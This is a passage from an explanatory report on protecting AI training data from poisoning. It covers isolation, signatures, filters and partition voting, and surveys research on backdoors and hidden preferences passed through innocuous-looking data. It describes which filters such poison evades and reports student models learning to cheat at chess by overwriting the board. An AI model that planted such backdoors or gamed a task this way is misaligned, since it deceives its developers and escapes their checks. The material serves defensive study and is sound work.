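| Acting as an insider | Reduces the number of people with access | Misuse permissions their job requires |

Isolation works best against changes to stored data, which the Microsoft link and the Hugging Face tokens made possible. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a training database and adds pictures of houses labelled "fighter planes". Isolation blocks this attack if the attacker comes in through a production server, but only divisions within the training environment can help if the attacker starts from an engineer's laptop inside it.

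Isolating the dataset leaves one connection for transferring data instead of many, but it doesn't protect that connection. The company still has to encrypt the transfer and verify that the data arrives unchanged. That check won't detect records an intruder altered before the transfer began.

A supplier's data may already be wrong when it reaches the client, as could have happened if an outsider had edited Scale AI's instruction manuals. OWASP's external area at least gives the client a place to hold the data while checking it.

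A supplier's model is harder to deal with because it contains no examples to inspect. OWASP points out that the buyer can't protect the model's parameters while someone is manipulating them. The buyer has to rely on careful choice of suppliers and on defences that work on a finished model, such as fine-tuning on clean data or comparing the outputs of several models.

In OWASP's example of false data in a live system, fake accounts post positive reviews so that a recommendation system promotes certain products. The 200 false chats are another example. Any company that trains on its customers' writing has to let that writing through the boundary, so it can't block this kind of attack without giving up the data.

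Isolation protects against some insiders but not others. It keeps out the many employees who run the website or answer customers and have no reason to open the training data. If different people must import and release each batch, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or has to fool a colleague. However, labellers have to set labels and the engineers who prepare the data have to change it, so both can poison the dataset without crossing the network boundary.

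### Frequent retraining

The quarantine works only if the developer can wait for a review before training on new data. The retailer's weekly cycle leaves time for one, but some models learn from new data within hours or minutes. OWASP treats continuous training as an exception to the usual pattern because it puts part of the training data in the live environment, where that data also needs protection.

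Suppose a much larger service receives 100,000 chats a day and retrains every hour, so each batch contains about 4,200 chats. At one minute per chat, a single reviewer would need about 70 hours to read a batch, so the service has to rely on automatic checks or small samples. It can still keep the separate network, the one-way import and the frozen snapshots, which protect older data. But poison that passes the automatic checks can reach customers within an hour or so after it is submitted.

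A system that updates itself after every conversation has no batch to quarantine. Its owner can keep a protected copy of an earlier model and restore it when something goes wrong, but this limits the damage only after customers have seen it.

Some developers avoid retraining by letting the model look up recent documents as it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. OWASP notes that these documents then control the model's behaviour much as training data does, and recommends the same protections for them. The live model must read the documents, so developers can't isolate them completely from production, but they can give the model read-only access and require a review before anyone changes the documents. Otherwise, an intruder who alters a document can affect the model's next answer without waiting for a training run.

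### Cost and delay

Isolation requires a second set of accounts, storage and monitoring, and people to review incoming data. Reading all of the retailer's 3,500 weekly chats at one minute each would take 58 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Reviewing only a sample takes less time but misses more poisoned chats.

Isolation also slows down corrections. If the retailer trains on Sundays, a mistake that a customer reports on Monday stays in the model for at least six days. Engineers who want to investigate the mistake may need permission to see the relevant training examples. They may be tempted to copy the dataset somewhere more convenient, or they may open a temporary connection and forget to close it. Either shortcut can undo the isolation without anyone noticing.

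An import that can only add records also complicates deletion. If a customer asks the retailer to erase a chat, someone has to delete it inside the training environment, including from the snapshots. The retailer therefore needs a controlled way to delete data, which an insider could misuse to poison the dataset by removing records.

Large developers have found stronger separation expensive even for other purposes. OpenAI says that meeting higher security standards in its research environments took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access to contain the models rather than to protect their training data from poisoning.

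Isolation would take much less work for a small company that fine-tunes a model once a year on a fixed set of documents. It could copy the documents to separate storage, have someone check them and disconnect the storage from the network. More data sources and more frequent training increase the work and also give an attacker more opportunities.

### The case for a single gate

Isolation can help against the 200 false chats by making them easier to find, even though it doesn't stop them from being imported. All new material arrives in one place, in batches of known size, before the company adds it to the data it already trusts.

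A reviewer who reads 100 random chats from the week's 3,500 will see about six of the false ones on average and has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one. If an attacker with write access to shared storage had instead spread 200 poisoned records across all 23,500, a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average, and the reviewer would have a 58% chance of seeing at least one.

A reviewer may read a false chat without recognising it. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten of the false chats they read, the chance of catching at least one in the weekly batch falls from 99.7% to about 44%. The chance could be much lower for correctly labelled poison, because it looks like ordinary data.

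A patient attacker could submit 10 false chats a week for 20 weeks. The reviewer's weekly sample would then have only a 25% chance of including one. Over the 20 weeks, the chance of seeing at least one would again be 99.7%, but the reviewer would have to read 2,000 chats, and by then many of the false ones would already be in the dataset. A single strange chat also looks less like an attack than six in one sample, so the retailer would need to keep records of suspicious chats and compare them from week to week.

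The single gate also concentrates the risk in the import machine, which handles all the untrusted material. An attacker who takes over that machine can add records to every batch. If it also runs the checks, the attacker can disable them. The company should therefore run the checks on a different machine and give the import machine no permission to release data.

Most developers also have more than one gate, and the argument for a single gate holds only for the material that passes through it. The retailer might import chats from its website, buy labelled examples from a supplier, download a base model and install software libraries. Each of these needs its own checks. If a company inspects customer chats carefully but installs software without checking it, an attacker has an easier way in.

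### Evidence that isolation works

OWASP, ETSI, NIST's draft and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) all propose some form of separation, but none gives a measurement of how much it reduces poisoning. Their case rests on the reasoning that an attacker without write access to a dataset can't change it.

That reasoning is strong for changes to stored data, and it doesn't depend on the details of machine learning. But a network diagram can't prove that a company has, in practice, removed every route from production to its training data. Forgotten connections, shared administrator accounts and backups on the wrong network could all leave a way in.

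A company could test this by giving a team of testers control of a production server and asking them to place harmless marked examples in the next training run. It would measure how many old records they could change, how many new ones reached the snapshot, and how long it took anyone to notice. Running the exercise before and after the company introduced isolation would give a rough measure of its effect, though not of how often real attackers try.

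Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* lists eight steps, including using trusted sources, recording who changed the data and when, and keeping earlier versions that can be restored. None of these steps, and none of MITRE's mitigations, separates training from production networks. Records and earlier versions help a company recover from a change, while isolation is meant to prevent it, so a company has reason to use both.

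### What current rules ask for

The UK government published its voluntary code on 31 January 2025. In it, the word "shall" marks what a company must do if it chooses to follow the code. Under Provision 6.3, developers shall create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to enforce separation and least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs.

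Under the same provision, "training data shall only be present in the training and development environments", unless the data is based on publicly available material. This exemption makes sense for keeping data secret but less sense for preventing poisoning, because an attacker who alters a company's copy of a public dataset can do as much harm as one who alters private data.

The provision is also hard to apply to data that customers create. The retailer's chats begin in production, and the website may need to keep them there so that customers can read them. In practice, a chat could count as training data only once the import copies it, after which the production copy no longer affects the dataset. It is unclear from the code whether this reading is intended.

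ETSI, one of Europe's official standards organisations, turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, reported that the UK government would soon update its code to match.

The ETSI provision on dedicated environments uses almost the same words as the UK code, including the exemption for public data. Neither document specifies a quarantine area, a one-way import or a read-only snapshot. One company could claim to comply by using a separate network and another by setting separate permissions on a shared one, though the second would still be exposed to attackers using stolen accounts.

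ETSI covers some of the attack routes that isolation doesn't block. Developers must check and clean their data, and do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. They must also document where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. However, ETSI lets the organisations that run AI systems weigh cost and risk tolerance when choosing controls, so a small company might justify a simpler arrangement than a bank.

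The US standards agency NIST is preparing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. The January 2026 draft covers predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applicants and learns from later hiring decisions. Its candidate controls include several relevant ones, among them system partitioning, separate test environments, restricting inputs to trusted sources, and provenance. NIST had not yet written guidance on how to apply them to AI. A support model that writes its own responses would come under a separate volume on generative AI.

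NIST planned to release the first full drafts by mid-2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project's web page still listed the January outline as its newest document. The page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, following an executive order that directs US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding but less specific. The European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 5, requires the technical solutions for high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training dataset. The law doesn't mention separate networks. A provider could use isolation to help meet this requirement, but would also need ways to detect poisoned data and deal with it. Paragraph 4 requires developers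 of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary retailer's support model would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 may never require its owner to protect the training data.

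## Signatures, filters and other checks on the data itself

Isolation keeps production systems away from stored training data, but an engineer inside the training environment can still edit an example, and a supplier can still deliver bad ones. A signature can expose the edit, but bad deliveries are harder to catch because someone has to judge the examples or test the model after training.

### The sequence in the joint guidance

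The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies issued the joint guidance *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Their advice on protecting a dataset amounts to a sequence of steps.

1. Before taking in a dataset, check it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, and don't store anything suspicious.
2. Sign the dataset as it comes in.
3. Keep it in an append-only database, where people can add entries but can't alter or erase old ones.
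4. Store every lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. Even cropping an image counts as a change.
5. Check the database's certificate each time a training run opens it.
6. If the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database for changes.

A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from the data with a secret key, so only someone who holds that key can produce it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to its owner.

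The agencies apply this to data for pretraining, fine-tuning and training on human feedback. They recommend the append-only database only "where feasible", since organisations sometimes need to delete old material.

Signed changes also help after an attack. If an auditor finds one malicious label, the provenance record shows who set it and what else that person changed.

### What a hash proves

Signing software first reduces the data to a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. If someone changes one label in a file of 1,000 security alerts from "malicious" to "benign", the file gets a completely different code. Hash functions are designed so that nobody can find an edit that leaves the code unchanged.

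The code for the whole file doesn't show which alert changed. OWASP recommends hashing individual dataset entries, which would identify alert 417. The company would also need to sign the full list of hashes, because otherwise someone could delete an alert and its hash without causing a mismatch.

An unsigned hash reveals tampering only if the attacker can't replace it, because an attacker who can edit both the file and the stored hash can make them match again. With a signature, the attacker would also need the secret key, so the company should keep the key away from the machines that hold the data.

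Suppose a contract labeller wrongly marked alert 417 as "benign" before the company signed the file. The signature will still be valid before every training run, because it proves only that the data hasn't changed since the company signed it, not that the label was right. An authorised employee can also sign a malicious change, although the record will then contain their name.

The guidance advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. But a supplier who hasn't noticed that the data is poisoned can still honestly certify this.

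OWASP also recommends recording a fingerprint of a model's parameters after training and comparing it before release. This would reveal that someone had replaced or edited the finished model, but it would not detect poisoned training data.

### Filters for suspicious content

To counter maliciously modified data, the agencies recommend looking for anomalies and cleaning the dataset before every process that changes a model's parameters. They also suggest adding more clean data, including artificial variations of existing examples, to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments cast doubt on this advice for backdoors, because a hundredfold increase in data made little difference.

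Besides relabelling by nearest neighbours and discarding high-loss examples, a developer can count unusual words or ask a language model to judge each example. Representation-based filters use a separate model to turn each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar lists, and then look for patterns in those numbers.

- Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect.
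- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the examples vary most and removes those furthest along it. SPECTRE is a refinement that first estimates the normal variation in a way that poisoned examples can't easily distort.
- An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits.

These methods work best when the poisoned examples are a minority and differ from the rest in a consistent way.

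Filters work well when the poison is conspicuous. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word-count filter and a language-model judge on a dataset with an odd trigger word. Both caught every poisoned example. The word-count filter raised no false alarms, while the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.

A less conspicuous dataset used ordinary text about Israeli dishes to implant a behaviour. The word-count filter missed all of it, but a judge given a description of the attack caught all of it. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks from Davies and colleagues (2025) that hide information in harmless variations between answers. A judge with the codebook, which real defenders rarely have, found every encoded example and kept every clean one.

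Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when every example is harmless, which leaves a filter with nothing to find. In their tests, defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another phase.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The hardest case for a content filter is data that looks innocent but passes on a trait of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the basic experiment works like this:

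1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although no training example mentions an animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

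Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the intermediate values it computes, in roughly the same direction for every prompt, which slightly changes the numbers it outputs. A student that starts as the same model can imitate those outputs by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats.

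The researchers tested this by removing the shift while the teacher generated its lists. Students trained on those lists showed almost none of the preference. Reversing the shift in a student that had already learned it removed more than half of the effect.

The explanation also accounts for some failures. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the shift directly didn't make the model name the animal, and the student didn't learn the preference either. A different model represents concepts differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't usually produce the same shift.

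### When subliminal learning fails

Subliminal learning can mostly disappear when the student's instructions change. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation). In the strongest case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of responses when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% without one. The original model named them in 8.9%. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

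*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teachers instructed to have a preference had a meaningful effect in only one of four models. Transfer failed for more complex biases, such as the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions each update can take. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters.

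Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this conclusion. The earlier comparison used the same learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the lowest ranks. With a suitable rate for each, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

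Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once there were 500,000 lists. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was a poor substitute, because the student models memorised them. A developer who tests a sample of a dataset, or trains on it with different settings, could therefore see no effect and still get a biased model from the full training run.

### Backdoors and cheating in the numbers

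In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can pass on more worrying behaviour than a harmless preference for an animal. They fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write lists of numbers. They trained student models on the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, about 90,000 lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none with male names or no name.

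In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers cheated no more than the original.

In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. These probabilities carry much more information than the chosen numbers. An attacker who supplies an ordinary dataset provides only the text. When the researchers trained a student on text alone, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million lists, peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

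Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer between different models when they tried to pass on skill at counting letters. They present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

### Hidden preferences in ordinary answers

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* is more practical because it uses ordinary text and works between different models. Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests concisely. They removed answers that matched about 100 patterns related to the target. They then had a language model rate each remaining answer three times and discarded any that showed a trace of favour towards the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for training a model to be concise.

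The table shows, in percent, how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after fine-tuning on answers from a different model, Gemma 3. Models trained on clean versions of the data scored close to zero.

| Defence | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random tenth, for comparison | 78 | 66 | 36 | 59 |
| Word counts, compared with a clean dataset | 84 | 68 | 34 | 57 |
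| Judge that knows the attack and the target | 68 | 46 | 32 | 55 |
| Reword every answer with another model | 24 | 32 | 52 | 22 |
| Activation clustering | 64 | 56 | 30 | 49 |
| Spectral signatures | 78 | 72 | 36 | 65 |
| SPECTRE | 82 | 56 | 36 | 57 |
| Isolation forest | 68 | 50 | 32 | 76 |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 56 | 34 | 36 | 0 |

None of the four representation-based filters reliably weakened the attack. The word-count filters and judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. Even with the unrealistic advantage of access to the actual poison, the classifier chose correctly among five classes only about 30% of the time.

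Rewording cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% and more than halved the one for Stalin, although it didn't help with the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of even the strongest defences as marginal, which understates how well rewording worked in the first two cases.

The attacker also needs to control much of the dataset. Except in tests of smaller shares, every answer in the datasets was poisoned. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than their number, so a dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simpler backdoors. The attack is therefore a threat mainly from someone who supplies a whole dataset or the model that writes it.

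According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the poisoned answers, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. For example, one answer that the informed judge removed from the pro-British dataset consoled a grieving pet owner with "Oh, love, how dreadful." Noticing that a dataset sounds British may be easier than finding every example that contributes to that impression, and a developer who notices could reject the whole dataset.

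Provenance records can show which model wrote the answers and what instructions it had. A developer who doesn't trust that model can keep the prompts and generate new answers with one they do trust.

### Voting over partitions

Partition voting does not require anyone to identify poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A poisoned example can affect only the classifier trained on its part.

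Suppose a developer trains 101 models, each on a separate part of the dataset, and they vote 70 to 31 that an alert is malicious. In the worst case, an attacker who alters one part controls the vote of the model trained on it. Switching that vote narrows the gap of 39 by two. After 19 switches the vote is 51 to 50 and the answer stands, but a 20th can make it 50 to 51.

In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer is safe against changes to

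(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2 parts, rounded down.

If the runner-up would win a tie, the developer first adds one to *n*₂.

The guarantee depends on how the developer assigns examples to parts. Levine and Feizi use a hash function to calculate each example's part from its own contents, so adding or deleting one example changes only one part. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one example at the start and move every later example to a different part.

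If the calculation that assigns examples to parts includes the label, a flip may move the example from one part to another, changing both. In the 70–31 vote, the guarantee would then cover only nine flips, because ten could affect 20 parts. If the calculation uses only the input, the example stays where it is and each flip changes one part, so the guarantee covers 19 flips.

Levine and Feizi use this input-only assignment in a version designed for label flips. Each classifier sees all the inputs but only the labels in its own part. This makes the individual classifiers more accurate, but it assumes that the attacker can't change any inputs.

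The table shows how many changes each version could withstand and still give a correct, guaranteed answer for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Images added or deleted | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

For CIFAR-10, randomised smoothing had reached 175 label flips. The figure for added or deleted images is much lower, at nine, because the data is divided and a classifier trained on a small part of it makes many mistakes on a hard task.

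*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger alone can't fool an unpoisoned model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is close to the best possible defence. The conjecture is that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If this is right, no defence can give strong guarantees for a task that needs most of the data.

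### What voting costs for language models

Each token a language model generates affects the rest of its response, so a guarantee for a single vote doesn't cover a sentence. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method to sequences. They distinguish between preventing any change to a response and preventing one particular harmful response.

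Producing a chosen harmful response is often harder for the attacker than just changing the response. Suppose 60 of 101 models predict "refund" as the next word, 30 predict "replace" and 11 predict "transfer". By altering 16 parts, the attacker can put "replace" ahead of "refund" by 46 votes to 44. The attacker has to alter 25 parts to make "transfer" win by 36 votes to 35.

Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee some of an AI agent's commands against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. With preference training, they could guarantee stretches of eight tokens against any change.

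Many of the attacks use more poisoned examples than these guarantees cover. If an attacker adds 250 examples and the hash function spreads them evenly, about 93 of 101 parts will contain at least one, while the guarantee for the 70–31 vote covers only 19 poisoned examples. But a model with only two or three poisoned examples in its part is unlikely to learn a backdoor that takes dozens. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting reduced the success of real backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, so the defence can help even where the guarantee doesn't apply.

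Training takes about as much compute as usual, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Using the models takes much more, because the developer has to run all of them for every token. If there are 101 models, each with 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes apiece, they take up about 1.6 terabytes. Splitting a fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples among them leaves each model with only about 99. The developer can save time by fine-tuning only some of the parameters and sharing the rest, but this weakens the guarantees.

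The joint guidance also recommends combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. It doesn't specify that they should be trained on separate data. If every model trains on the same poisoned dataset, they may all learn the same backdoor and give the same wrong output when it is triggered.

### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for signs of poisoning after training. Draganov and colleagues compared three kinds of audit on versions of Gemma 3, some of which they had poisoned to favour Reagan. One used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation. Another was to have the model complete a sentence such as "My loyalty is to". The simplest was to ask the model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was.

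Direct questioning flagged the poisoned model in every evaluation, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of its evaluations. Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models, and the sentence completions gave mixed results.

False alarms on that scale would make the test hard to use. If one model in 100 is poisoned, a test that catches every poisoned model and wrongly flags 30% of the clean ones will flag about 31 models, only one of which is poisoned.

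The researchers then tested backdoored models that favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions and sentence completions were both much worse at detecting this preference, so the low miss rate for the simple attack can't be assumed to hold for backdoors. Even this trigger was fairly easy to find by chance, because prompts about the United States also brought out some of the preference.

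Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, which may reveal a change that doesn't show in its answers. They didn't test this against their own attack.

Monitoring a model after release can also miss poisoning. The joint guidance advises that slow changes in performance probably come from drift, the natural change in a model's inputs over time, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. But a backdoor may not affect performance until someone uses the trigger, and an attacker who adds a few false examples each week could cause a slow decline that looks like drift.
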